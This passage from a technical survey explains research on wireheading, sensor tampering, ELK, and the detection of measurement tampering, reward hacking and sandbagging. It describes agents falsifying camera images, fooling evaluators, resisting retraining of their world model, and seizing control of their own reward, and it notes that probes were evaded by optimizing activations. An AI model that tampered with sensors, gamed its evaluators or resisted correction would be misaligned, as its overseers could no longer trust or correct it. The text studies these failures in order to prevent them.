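The three agents that use the box all have utility functions that depend on observations. In 2012, Hibbard proposed defining utility over the hidden variables of the agent's world model instead. As an example, he says that he can't see his dogs but is confident they are in the kitchen, and he believes they are resting because he can't hear them. He wants the dogs to be well, so a film of happy dogs would not satisfy him.

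The agent first has to find a world model. Its candidates are programs q that produce observations in response to actions, partly at random. P(h | q) is the probability that q produces the observations in the history h, given the actions in h. The prior probability of a program is 2^(−|q|), where |q| is its length in bits, so shorter programs start with an advantage. The agent adopts the most probable program:

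λ(h) = the q that maximizes P(h | q) × 2^(−|q|).

For example, suppose the observations so far are 1, 0, 1. A program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 gives them a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that tosses a fair coin gives them 0.125. If the coin program is one bit shorter, its prior is twice as high and the agent adopts it. After a hundred observations, eighty of them 1s, the longer program's better fit would far outweigh its extra bit.

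The agent then computes utility from the model. Let z be a complete history of the model's internal states, and let u_q(h, z) be the utility of the history h if z is what really happened. The agent doesn't know z, so it takes an average:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z), summed over z.

Suppose a cleaning robot gets a utility of 1 for a clean floor and 0 for a dirty one. If it has taped a picture over its lens and its model gives a probability of 0.3 that the floor is clean, its utility is 0.3, whatever the picture shows. The calculation uses the robot's actions as well as its observations, because without the actions the model would have no record of the tape and might treat the picture as evidence about the floor.

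The planner applies this utility function to every future it imagines. Hibbard's book distinguishes between the actual history and an imagined one, where the 2012 paper uses the same letter for both. The agent infers its model from the actual history and uses that one model to score every imagined continuation. This is the same precaution as in current-reward planning, and it prevents an agent from raising its score by planning to acquire a model that would rate its plans more highly.

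But the model should improve as the agent learns, and the utility function changes with it. Hibbard recognizes that this brings back the problem of goal preservation, since the agent may have a reason to remove the updates from its design.

No known algorithm finds the most probable program in general. Hibbard therefore suggests Markov decision processes and *dynamic Bayesian networks*, which are sets of rules that give the probability of each variable's next value from the current values of others. Practical methods can learn such models, although they may not find the best one.

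### A hidden bit and two sensors

Hibbard's first example is a world built around one bit, s_t, which is either true or false. It normally follows the rule

s_t = s_{t−2} xor s_{t−3},

where "xor" gives true if exactly one of the two bits is true. With probability 0.01, the result flips. One sensor shows s_t and another shows s_{t−2}. At each step the agent names a bit a_t and gets a utility of 1 if it equals s_{t−1}, the bit that neither sensor shows at that moment. The agent also has a switch that replaces both sensor readings with bits of its own choice. This switch is the delusion box.

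The designers can't write s_{t−1} into the utility function, because the agent doesn't yet have a model that contains it. So they write a *specification* of it, in this case "the environment variable that neither sensor shows". The agent learns its model during a training period, then finds the variable that matches the specification and starts to maximize utility.

Hibbard argues that the agent will very probably learn the true rules. As long as no flip occurs, the two sensors usually go through a cycle of seven steps. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, too few to keep track of seven steps, so the world must contain at least three variables. If the agent switches the box on for a few steps and then off again, the cycle usually continues as if the box had never been on, so something behind the sensors must have kept track of the step. Hibbard wrote a short program that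 tried 1,458 combinations of simple rules and starting values, and only the true rule reproduced the cycle. The agent could still learn the wrong rules, for instance if the random flips happened to coincide with one of its actions and it mistook the action for their cause.

We can now calculate what the box costs. An agent that watches saw s_{t−1} on its first sensor one step earlier, so it names the right bit with probability 1. If it was blind for that one step, it can work out s_{t−1} from s_{t−3} and s_{t−4}, both of which it saw, and it is right unless the bit flipped. After two blind steps it can use the same two bits, so the probability is still 0.99. After three blind steps it hasn't seen s_{t−3} either and has to work that out as well. It is then right if neither bit flipped or if both did, because two flips cancel:

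0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802.

In general, if k possible flips affect the answer, the agent is right with probability (1 + 0.98^k)/2.

| Blind steps in a row | Flips that affect the answer | Probability of naming the right bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.9802 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.9706 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.9612 |
| 70 | 40 | 0.72 |

The probability approaches 0.5, which is no better than guessing. (Hibbard's book gives 0.99 for an agent that watches, but his own equations give 1.) The agent therefore leaves the switch alone. It could make the sensors display anything, but no display would raise its utility.

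An agent with a slightly different goal would use the box, for example if it got a utility of 1 for naming the bit that its first sensor *displays*. Without the switch, it has to predict s_t and is right 99% of the time, but with the switch it can set the display to "true", name "true", and be right every time.

### When the agent has no reason to look

Hibbard's general explanation is that agents with model-based utility functions need accurate estimates of the hidden variables, so they have to keep observing the world. He acknowledges that he demonstrates this with examples and doesn't prove it for any broad class of agents. Both examples are also favourable to his explanation, because the agent's whole task is to guess a bit it can't influence, so any loss of information directly lowers its score. By contrast, a cleaning robot needs to see the floor only as far as that helps it clean.

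Even in the first example, the agent has only a weak reason to watch. One blind step lowers its utility by 0.01 on the following step and has no effect after that, provided it looks again. If running the sensors lowered utility by 0.02 per step, the agent would do better to stay blind some of the time. This wouldn't be delusion, since the agent would know that it was guessing. But designers can't count on this kind of utility function to make an agent monitor something continuously.

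Hibbard's second example shows the same thing. A bit keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent gets a utility of 1 for predicting it one step ahead. A sensor shows the bit, and the agent can again overwrite the reading. The specification is "the environment variable that is observed", which refers to the bit itself, not the reading. By Hibbard's calculation, an agent that watches the bit predicts correctly three times out of four and guesses the fourth time, for an average of 0.875, while an agent that always uses the box averages 0.5. Always using the box is therefore a bad choice. But once the agent has seen a new value, it learns nothing more from the sensor until the next value is drawn, so until then it has no reason to prefer a true reading to a false one.

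In a deterministic world, the agent can eventually stop observing. If the bit in the first example never flipped, three consecutive values would be enough to predict it forever. Hibbard notes this, but replies that our universe is fundamentally stochastic, so real agents will always benefit from new observations. Without randomness, the agent would be indifferent to the box because false readings would neither help nor harm it, and it would still do its task correctly as long as its model was right.

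### Finding the right variable

The specification has to match something in the agent's learned model. Hibbard distinguishes three situations. If the designers know the environment completely, as with chess, they can build in the model and write the utility function in terms of it. If they know nothing about the environment, they can't define a model-based utility function at all. The physical world is an intermediate case, since designers know that it contains people, buildings and businesses but can't describe it all in advance. They could identify a person by a name, an address and some photographs, and define the utility as 1 when that person is healthy. If nothing in the learned model fits the description, or several things do, the agent fails or has to keep learning.

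The agent could also match the description to the wrong variable. It might match "John Smith is healthy" to a variable for what his medical records say. Records are part of the world and the agent can change them, so it would gain by falsifying them without altering its own sensors. Hibbard assumes that an algorithm for matching descriptions to variables exists and leaves the details open.

The model must also be accurate. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, replies that an agent with a bad model will have much simpler problems than wireheading. For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is true, but an agent that made that mistake would do badly by its own measure. An agent that mistakes a picture of a clean floor for a clean floor does well by its own measure, so it has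 little reason to look for the mistake.

In the two examples, the agent can tell the sensor from the world because the world's state depends on its earlier states. The pattern continues while the box is on, and the agent sees this when it switches the box off. If the world took an independent random value at every step, the agent would have no such evidence. The shortest model might then contain only the sensor reading, and a specification could match only that reading.

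### Utility functions that endorse delusion

In an appendix to their 2016 paper on value reinforcement learning, Everitt and Hutter examine Hibbard's argument in a simple formal model. They divide the state of the world into the *delusion* d, a function that turns the true reward into the reward the agent receives, and the *inner state* w, which is everything else. If the agent hasn't tampered with anything, d leaves the reward unchanged. A utility function is *inner-state-based* if it depends only on w.

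If B(w | a) is the probability that action a leads to the inner state w, an agent with such a utility function values the action at

V(a) = Σ B(w | a) u(w), summed over w.

The delusion no longer appears because the probabilities of all the delusions that could accompany w add up to the probability of w, so the agent gains nothing by choosing one delusion over another.

This result requires the condition on u. Everitt and Hutter give a counterexample in which utility is a function of the state and still rewards delusion:

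u(w, d) = d(u′(w)),

where u′(w) is the true reward for the inner state. In a chess game, u′ might be 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the agent expects to win 60% of its games, honest play is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it chooses the delusion that turns every reward into 1, it gets a utility of 1 even when it loses. The agent knows exactly what state the world is in, including the fact that it has tampered with its reward, and this is the state it prefers.

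Hibbard told Everitt and Hutter privately that his model-based utility functions differ in spirit from inner-state-based ones. They report this in a footnote and add that a similar argument against wireheading seems to apply to both. In any case, the counterexample shows that defining utility over states is not enough to make a design safe, because the state includes the sensors and the tampering. The designers also have to make sure that the utility function ignores that part of the state.

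This is harder if the agent learns its utility function. The function in the counterexample agrees with every reward the agent receives, even after tampering, so no observed reward can count against it. If the agent's candidate utility functions include ones like this, the agent may come to believe that the received reward is what matters. Everitt and Hutter think a low enough prior probability might keep these functions from having much influence. The problem doesn't arise if all the candidates are inner-state-based, because any weighted average of them is also inner-state-based.

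A utility function can also satisfy the condition approximately. If changing the delusion never changes the utility by more than ε, the agent will give up at most ε of expected utility for a delusion. Everitt and Hutter suggest utility functions that divide the description of the world into many small overlapping pieces, score each piece by the same rule and add up the scores. If the sensors occupy only a few of these pieces, tampering with them changes the total little. This would work only if the agent's description of the world is laid out much like the world, and if people care about roughly the same things everywhere. A utility function that counts happy people wherever they live might qualify, but one that concerns a single floor might not, because that floor could take up as little of the description as the sensors do.

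### Universal agents with other goals

AIXI maximizes reward, so it would use the delusion box. Researchers have proposed versions with other goals, including Hibbard's and the knowledge-seeking agents, but *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) seems to be the first paper to define AIXI rigorously for a general class of utility functions. These utility functions assign a number to an entire history of actions and observations, which may be infinitely long, and don't have to involve rewards.

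Some of these functions have no optimal policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t gives a utility of 1 − 1/t. The agent gets 0.9 by pressing at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100, so waiting another step is always better, but never pressing the button gives 0. Wyeth and Hutter rule out such cases by requiring the utility function to be *continuous*, meaning that a long enough beginning of a history determines its utility almost completely. They prove that an optimal policy then exists.

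AIXI considers every program that might describe its environment, and some of these programs produce a few observations and then nothing more. No algorithm can identify all of them in advance, so the probabilities of the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Researchers often interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter instead propose treating it as ignorance about what comes next, and calculating a policy's value by assuming the worst continuation that the agent considers possible.

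One of their examples shows that the agent's preferred action can depend on whether the end of the interaction means death or ignorance. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a chance of 1/2 that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has a weight of 2^(−t). If the end means death, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent prefers action 1. If the end means ignorance, even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 per step, because 1 is the lowest reward in this world. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent prefers action 2. When the lowest possible reward is 0, the two interpretations give the same value. Treating the end as ignorance has another advantage. If a program can approximate the utility function and the agent's beliefs from below, it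 can also approximate the value of the best policy from below. This isn't generally true if the end means death.

The theorem applies whether or not a goal resists delusion. Discounted sums of rewards and of Hibbard's model-based utilities are both continuous, because the distant future contributes almost nothing to either sum. An agent maximizing either one therefore has an optimal policy, and for the reward maximizer that policy is to use the delusion box.

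Both also keep the agent outside its environment, as AIXI is. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares this position to that of a person playing a video game. A delusion box lets the agent change what it observes, but nothing in the environment can modify the agent itself.

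## Fake pictures on the camera: rewarding what the agent believes

To study sensor tampering, Everitt and colleagues change the board of rocks and diamonds so that the agent sees an image of only the four tiles to its upper right. After each step, the reward function counts the diamonds that the agent's latest image shows in the goal area.

Two other tiles falsify the image. Each time the agent steps on the first, a fake diamond appears on one of the four tiles it sees. The second adds a fake rock in the same way. Everitt and colleagues compare the fakes to pictures taped to part of a camera lens, because they follow the agent wherever it walks. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, all of them disappear and it sees clearly again.

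### Why the latest image pays for fakes

Suppose the agent needs 3 steps to push the one real diamond into the goal area, and 12 steps to collect four fake diamonds and walk to a place where all four visible tiles lie in the goal area. After that, the real diamond earns 1 point per step and the four fakes together earn 4. In an episode of m steps, pushing the real diamond earns m − 3 points and tampering earns 4(m − 12), so tampering earns more points in any episode longer than 15 steps. In a 100-step episode, tampering earns 352 points instead of 97.

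Everitt and colleagues' Claim 6 is that a standard agent may therefore have an instrumental goal to tamper with its sensors. As with the picture over the cleaning robot's lens, planning with the current reward function doesn't remove this incentive. The relation between board and image is also harder to hold fixed than a reward function, because a planner can run its current reward function on any input, but this relation takes a state of the world as its input.

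One restraint on the agent is that it plans with the same image it falsifies, so four fake diamonds block its view of the board. Giving the reward function a separate camera would remove this restraint, because the agent could then falsify that camera's image and keep its own clear.

### Rewarding the whole history

The latest image doesn't show how the diamonds got there, but the agent's history does. A *history-based* reward function takes every observation and action so far as its input:

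R_t = R(O_1, A_1, …, O_t; Θ_t).

Claim 7 is that if a deterministic policy reliably does the task, some history-based reward function avoids the sensor-tampering problem. The proof relies on the fact that a history shows whether the agent has followed a given deterministic policy. The function can therefore reward the agent as long as it has followed the policy and stop once it deviates. On this board, the function would reward an agent that takes one step up, moves to the right and then stops.

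To write that function, the designers must already know the policy, and then it would be easier to install the policy directly. The function also can't help them find a better policy, because it rewards only one sequence of moves. If the agent has five possible moves, there are almost ten million sequences of ten moves. Designers want a function that rewards a finished job however the agent did it. On the small board they could write one that counts the agent's visits to the two special tiles and ignores the fakes, but in a real house they don't have a list of everything that can falsify an image.

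A history-based reward function also can't prevent reward-function tampering by itself, because once the agent installs a new function, the old one no longer determines its reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two fixes, so that the agent plans by applying its current reward function to whole predicted histories.

### Rewarding the belief state

A planner that predicts future observations usually condenses its history into a *belief state* B_t, which contains whatever the history implies about the future:

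P(future observations | history, π) = P(future observations | B_t, π).

The belief state may be a list of probabilities for the possible hidden states of the world, or the internal state of a recurrent neural network. Everitt and colleagues compute the reward from this belief state, as R(B_t; Θ), following Hibbard's idea of scoring the world model's hidden variables. Observations still inform the agent's beliefs, but they no longer enter the reward directly.

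The belief state can't contain more information than the history, so a history-based reward function could reward anything a belief-based one can. But the belief state is shorter and holds all the information the agent uses to plan. Everitt and colleagues leave it to experiments to show which kind of function is easier to design or train.

For this repair to work, the belief state has to track the real diamonds while the agent sees fake ones. Training a model to predict observations can encourage this. On the board, the agent starts with a clear view and can restore it after tampering. To predict what the agent will see once the view is restored, the model has to retain the real diamonds' locations. If the fakes were permanent and covered everything, no later image would depend on the real diamonds, and a model that didn't retain their locations would predict just as well.

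Training can give the model only a weak incentive to remember where a covered diamond is, even if the fake pictures are later removed. Suppose the diamond is equally likely to be inside or outside the goal area, and a model that has forgotten its location guesses. The model loses one bit of predictive accuracy each time the view clears. If that happens once in 1,000 steps of training, the average loss is 0.001 bits per step, and a network of limited size may gain more by improving its predictions elsewhere. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. If the purpose is to predict images, a covered diamond matters only to the extent that it affects later images.

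The reward function can also give the agent some encouragement to check, by giving reward only when the belief state makes it clear that the task is done. For example, it could give none until the agent is 95% sure that a diamond is in the goal area. An agent with four fake pictures on its lens would then have a reason to remove them and look, provided that looking can show whether a diamond is there.

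The reward function also has to score belief states correctly. If it gives some unusual belief state the reward meant for a finished task, the agent can earn that reward by getting itself into that state. The problem here is an error in the reward function rather than tampering, as it was with the reward function that ignored the dirt in the hallway.

### Retraining the world model

Two world models can represent the same belief differently. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, the world has two possible states, and an agent is 90% sure that the first is the true one. One model represents this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). Suppose the first state is "the diamond is in the goal area" and the reward is the first number in the belief state.

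| What the agent believes | Old model's belief state | Reward | Retrained model's belief state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sure the diamond is in the goal area | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 |
| 90% sure the diamond is outside it | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 |

If retraining replaces the first model with the second, the agent starts pushing diamonds out of the goal area, even though neither the board nor the reward function has changed. This is another source of time-inconsistency, and the two kinds of planner respond to it as they do to changes in the reward function.

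Suppose ten steps remain, and the agent can become 90% sure of either outcome. A TI-considering agent scores everything with the old model. If it keeps that model, it expects a reward of 10 × 0.9 = 9. If it lets the designers retrain it, it expects its later choices to keep the diamond outside, for a reward of 10 × 0.1 = 1. So it has a reason to resist retraining. Claim 8 is that such an agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its world model. The agent could also accept the new model and change the reward function to match, here by making the function read the second number.

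A TI-ignoring agent expects the old model to govern all its later choices, so it has no reason to influence the retraining (Claim 9). Like the corresponding claim about reward functions, this one assumes that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. It also assumes a fixed reward function, and the designers must make the agent assume that it won't consult its later models for information about the world. A retrained model contains information from new data, so an agent that expected to consult it could have a reason to influence what it learns.

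By Claim 9, the TI-ignoring agent does not resist the retraining, but afterwards it still pushes the diamond out when the designers want it pushed in. Designers correct a reward function only occasionally, but they may retrain a world model all the time, and after every update they would have to check that the reward function still interprets the belief state correctly. They can also combine the two designs by making an agent TI-considering about its reward function and TI-ignoring about its world model.

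### Goals whose terms disappear

Swapping two numbers is easy to undo once somebody notices it, but a better model of the world may have nothing that corresponds to the old goal. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls an agent's model of its environment its *ontology*. He calls it an *ontological crisis* when the agent replaces that model and its goal is no longer well defined. His example is an agent that learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it computes from the movement of atoms. If its designers replace its model with a quantum one, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not include them at all.

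An agent avoids the crisis if its utility function depends only on its observations, which stay the same when its model changes. de Blanc rejects this solution because people who build agents care about changes in the environment, and an agent may manipulate any signal that stands in for them.

He proposes translating the utility function. Let O_0 be the old model and O_1 the new one, each with a finite number of hidden states. A mapping φ gives, for every new state, a probability distribution over the old states. If U is the old utility function, the new one is

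U_new(s) = Σ φ(s′ | s) U(s′), summed over the old states s′.

To find φ, a program also searches for a second mapping ψ from old states to new ones. It adjusts both mappings so that each model reproduces the other's predictions as closely as possible. For instance, translating a new state into the old model with φ, applying an action there and translating the result back with ψ should predict the action's effect in the new model. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings for corresponding states. The program measures the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

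de Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor that it believes to have four cells. It can move left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. The program started from random mappings and improved them in small steps, and it settled on different solutions in different runs. In the best of ten runs, φ sent the two ends to the two ends, the second cell to the old second cell and the fourth to the old third. It divided the middle cell almost evenly between the old second and third. The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, as one would hope.

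The translation was less accurate in the middle of the corridor. According to the published matrices, a step to the right from the second of the five cells leads, by way of the old model, to the third cell with probability 0.28 and to the fourth with probability 0.72, although it actually always leads to the third. The goal still carried over because the agent can see the right end, which looks the same in both models. If the goal had been to stand in the old model's third cell, the new utility would be 1 in the new model's fourth cell and about 0.5 in its third.

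This reliance on sensors is a weakness when the sensors can be tampered with. Suppose the old model has the states "diamond" and "no diamond", and the new one distinguishes a diamond, a picture of a diamond and neither. The picture produces the same image as the diamond, so φ has to translate "picture" as "diamond" to match the sensor readings, and the picture gets the diamond's full utility. If diamonds and pictures respond differently to some action, that counts against this translation, but nothing in the method favours the distinction people care about. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) treats wireheading as a case of a wider problem, in which a link that held in familiar situations no longer holds in new ones and the AI has to extend the original concept to them.

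de Blanc calls his own method ad hoc. It covers only models with finitely many states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and motors.

### The diamond in the vault

Designers could train a second program to find the answer to a question in the new model, instead of translating a goal from an old one. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how to do this when people can't check the answer. In their setup, a model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner searches for actions that lead to good-looking predictions. Some of these actions tamper with the cameras. The model may well represent the tampering, since tampering affects what the cameras will show, but it outputs only the predicted video.

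The standard illustration is a vault that contains a diamond and many automated defences. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* describes a predictor that takes in the vault's video stream and a plan for its machinery. The planner looks for plans after which the video still shows a diamond. One such plan is to put a screen with a picture of a diamond in front of the camera.

The second program, the *reporter*, reads the predictor's internal state and answers "Is the diamond in the vault?" It does the job of a belief-based reward function. People train it on cases they can judge, and two very different reporters can do well on them: a *direct translator*, which reports what the predictor's state implies about the diamond, and a *human simulator*, which reports what a person watching the video would conclude. They agree as long as the video is accurate, but when a screen covers the camera, the human simulator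 answers "yes". *Core assumptions of ELK* adds that the predictor's ontology may be arbitrarily alien to people, so they can't simply look up the diamond in it.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) makes the problem precise with causal influence diagrams. An agent's answer is *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it is the most probable value under the agent's own model, given its observations. For example, if an honest agent that answers questions about the weather learns that the wind gauge is stuck on "no wind", it stops repeating the reading and infers the wind from the other instruments. The agent may know more than the people asking, even if both receive the same data. A person can receive every laser measurement a drone makes and still be unable to tell the shape of the object in front of the drone.

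Friedl and colleagues prove that for sufficiently capable agents with enough information, honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. This suggests rewarding correct answers, but designers can only reward answers that some evaluator, human or not, judges correct. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that reports the evaluator's best guess an *evaluation simulator*.

Suppose the evaluator judges 1,000 answers about the vault and makes 20 mistakes that follow a learnable pattern. A truthful agent scores 980 points and an evaluation simulator scores 1,000. One theorem generalizes this: if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that performs optimally under all conditions is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, both agents score 1,000. A second theorem shows that the training method may then produce the evaluation simulator if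 the evaluator would make mistakes under some conditions outside the training set and the method does not favor one agent over another when both do equally well in training.

This impossibility theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that such training can't guarantee honesty, but not how often the training would produce the simulator. It also doesn't cover methods that examine the agent's internal workings, or training that happens to favour honest agents over simulators that score equally well. However, the theorem holds even when the agent and its designers describe the world with the same variables, which Friedl and colleagues assume, setting de Blanc's problem aside.

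*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model with a range of evaluators, telling it how good each one is, and then asking the deployed model for output that an ideal evaluator would approve. The ideal evaluator never appears in training, so the method depends on the model generalizing correctly from the evaluators that do.

### Detecting falsified measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tampering can be detected from a predictor's internals. In its main dataset, the vault is a short Python program. A list starts with a diamond in it, then a "protector" and a "robber" each run some code. Three measurements check whether the shiniest object in the vault is as shiny as a diamond, whether the hardest is as hard as one, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". The robber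 might replace the diamond with a hard rock after the protector has rewritten the other two tests to pass.

They trained a language model to predict the measurements, so its internal activations serve as the belief state. The training data contain *trusted* examples, in which the measurements are always right, and *untrusted* ones, in which they may be wrong. In the untrusted training set, 40% of the programs pass all three tests with the diamond in place, and 10% pass all three without it. The task is to tell these two groups apart without labels for the untrusted examples. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen real diamond ranks above a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

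The best method uses failed tampering. When tampering fools only two of the three tests, the measurements disagree, which never happens in the trusted data. Roger and colleagues trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to recognize this disagreement. They then applied it to programs whose measurements all agree, expecting successful tampering to look similar inside the model. It scored 0.93. Another probe, trained to tell trusted positive examples from untrusted ones in the hope that fakes would look the least like trusted examples, scored 0.91.

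A third method, exclusion fine-tuning, retrains the model but leaves out its overall verdict on the untrusted examples that pass every test. This was supposed to make the model base its verdict on the diamond itself, without learning to treat signs of tampering as evidence that the diamond is there. The method scored 0.89, but a simpler variant that this explanation doesn't cover scored 0.90, so Roger and colleagues doubt the explanation.

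The paper is inconsistent about how the methods compare with a probe trained on the true labels. According to its account of the results, none of the methods comes close to that probe, but according to its summary table, four do. The researchers did use the true labels to decide which methods to present.

Results on the other three datasets were worse:

- In the first, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that has to earn a certain profit and may deceive an auditor. The disagreement probe did best but remained far from perfect, although a probe trained on the true labels was almost perfect.
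- The second asked whether a text met a condition that triggers certain revisions, when other conditions could trigger similar ones. The same probe beat simple baselines but stayed well below the supervised probe.
- The third asked whether a program that passes its tests is correct. No method beat the simplest baselines.

In the last two datasets, failed tampering doesn't leave strong evidence, which may explain part of the difference. The good results on the vault may also depend on how the researchers generated the vault data. When they replaced Python's keywords and symbols with random letters, the scores hardly changed, so the models were mostly picking up patterns in the data rather than using what they knew about code.

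In these experiments, the researchers wrote the tampering code by hand, and no planner searched for actions that the probes would miss. An agent would gain by finding such actions if designers subtracted a probe's output from its reward. Roger and colleagues leave testing this to future work. In *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a post about the same work, they still guess that tampering is the most important and tractable case of eliciting latent knowledge.

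### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later datasets come closer to real agents. METR's *MALT* (2025) contains 10,919 records of agents working on software and research problems, from 21 models and 403 tasks. It focuses on reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The researchers instructed the models to misbehave in some runs. In others, the models misbehaved unprompted, and the researchers found these cases by looking for unusual scores, searching for keywords and reading the records. If a model cheated without producing an unusual score or a revealing word, the run was less likely to enter the dataset as an example of cheating, so a detector that does well on MALT could still miss the subtlest cases.

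Two tests of detection gave discouraging results. In a December 2025 exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute, one team prepared models that underperformed on some evaluations, along with decoys that had distracting habits such as switching languages. A second team tried to find the underperformers using ten methods, some of which examined internal activations, and had mixed success. Redwood Research's *Research sabotage in ML codebases* describes nine machine-learning projects with sabotaged variants. Neither leading language models nor people working with them reliably caught the sabotage.

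Both tests concern hidden misconduct in general. *SciCheck* (2026) deals with falsified statistics in a researcher's record of training a neural network. The cheat fabricates the end of a run by reusing genuine statistics and adding noise of the same size as the natural variation. Three standard anomaly detectors ranked a fabricated run as more suspicious than an honest one with probability at most 0.56. The same kind of detector easily caught other attacks. For example, one of the three scored 0.98 on one network and 1.00 on another at detecting corrupted training labels.

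No threshold can help when false data look just like true data, so *SciCheck* adds spot-checks. If a share s of the run is fabricated and the checker examines ten segments chosen at random, it misses the fabrication with probability (1 − s)^10, which is about 11% for s = 0.2. A spot-check gives the checker an observation that depends on the facts and not on the fakes, as clearing the lens does for the agent on the board.

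Reading a model's internal state might make such a check unnecessary, if that state represents the truth. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reviews work in which simple probes detect whether a statement is true even when the model's output is false. It also cautions that methods that search for truth without labels, by looking for logically consistent answers, may find whatever feature is most prominent instead. In one attack it describes, researchers optimized a model's activations until the probes detected nothing, but the harmful behaviour remained.

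Some of the positive evidence comes from models in which researchers implanted a secret or a fault. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a method by Ryd and colleagues that recovered almost all the hidden ability of models that were told to underperform or that performed well only when given a password. The method trains the model first on worked examples from a weaker model, then by reinforcement learning with the weaker model as judge. But the paper also reports earlier findings that simple prompting, or further training on unrelated harmless data, removes many implanted behaviours. Success on such models may therefore overstate how well the same methods would recover knowledge that a model hides but that researchers did not train it to hide.

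### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

All these methods assume that the agent has a world model to read. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that sufficiently general and capable agents must have learned one, even if nobody built it in. Since an agent's behaviour is a function of its activations, they conclude that its activations must encode the model.

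An agent has to make predictions to choose well, so an observer can learn what it predicts from its choices alone, without knowing how its network works. Suppose an agent gets ten pushes at a heavy diamond and can choose between two goals, moving it at least r times or moving it fewer than r times. A competent agent picks the likelier goal. If each push works with probability 0.7, "at least 7" succeeds 65% of the time and "at least 8" succeeds 38% of the time, so the agent picks "at least 7" but rejects "at least 8" in favor of "fewer than 8". An observer who sees this switch can infer that the agent puts the chance of a push working between about 0.65 and 0.74, and more pushes would narrow that range.

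An agent with a single fixed goal offers few such choices, so the result concerns agents that can pursue many goals. Richens and colleagues give an algorithm for recovering the world model and hope that later versions will scale to larger environments. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly random worlds and to agents that see only part of their world, like the one with four visible tiles.

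Whether an agent needs to keep track of a diamond behind a fake picture depends on which goals it is good at. An agent that can reliably bring about any sequence of images needs to predict images, but it needs to track the diamond only if some of its goals depend on whether the diamond is there, such as seeing a diamond after clearing the lens. The observer also has to be able to state such a goal. If the observer can describe the task only in terms of what the camera shows, the agent's choices reveal what it predicts the camera will show.

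Richens and Everitt showed that an agent able to adapt to every change in its environment must have learned the environment's causal structure. Friedl and colleagues also caution that this theorem takes the agent's utility function as given. An evaluation simulator could satisfy the theorem too, since it needs an accurate model of the vault, the screen and the person watching to predict what that person will believe.

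## A reward model learned from recorded reward

On the board of rocks and diamonds, the designers write the reward function, and the planner can apply it to any state it imagines. For most real tasks, nobody can write such a function. The agent records the reward it receives after each step, and a training program fits a model to these records. The planner can then use the model to score imagined states, as current-reward planning requires. But several models can fit the same records, and some of them assign high reward to tampering.

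In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) start from this ambiguity. They analyse an idealized agent that learns about its goal from its observations and find that it can never tell the message from what it refers to. They conclude that this gives the agent a reason to take control of its own reward.

### The box and the camera

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument using an imaginary magic box. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. The number is always right, so the designers don't have to worry about rewarding the wrong thing. They point a camera at the box, a program reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward.

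The agent has to work out where its reward comes from. On the *box hypothesis*, the reward is the number on the box. On the *camera hypothesis*, it is the number that the camera sees. (Cohen calls these the distal and the proximal model. There are others, such as the number that travels down the wire behind the camera.)

As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, the two numbers are equal, so both hypotheses give every recorded reward the same probability. By Bayes' rule, their relative odds then stay where the agent started, whether it has observed ten steps or a million.

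The agent can settle the question by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. It then records the number on the paper as its reward, which refutes the box hypothesis. No experiment could favor the box hypothesis, because every reward the agent records has passed through the camera.

### Six assumptions

The argument needs six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would. Cohen's example is an agent that plays a series of video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to guess early on what each game rewards, test the guess and spend its remaining turns profiting from it.
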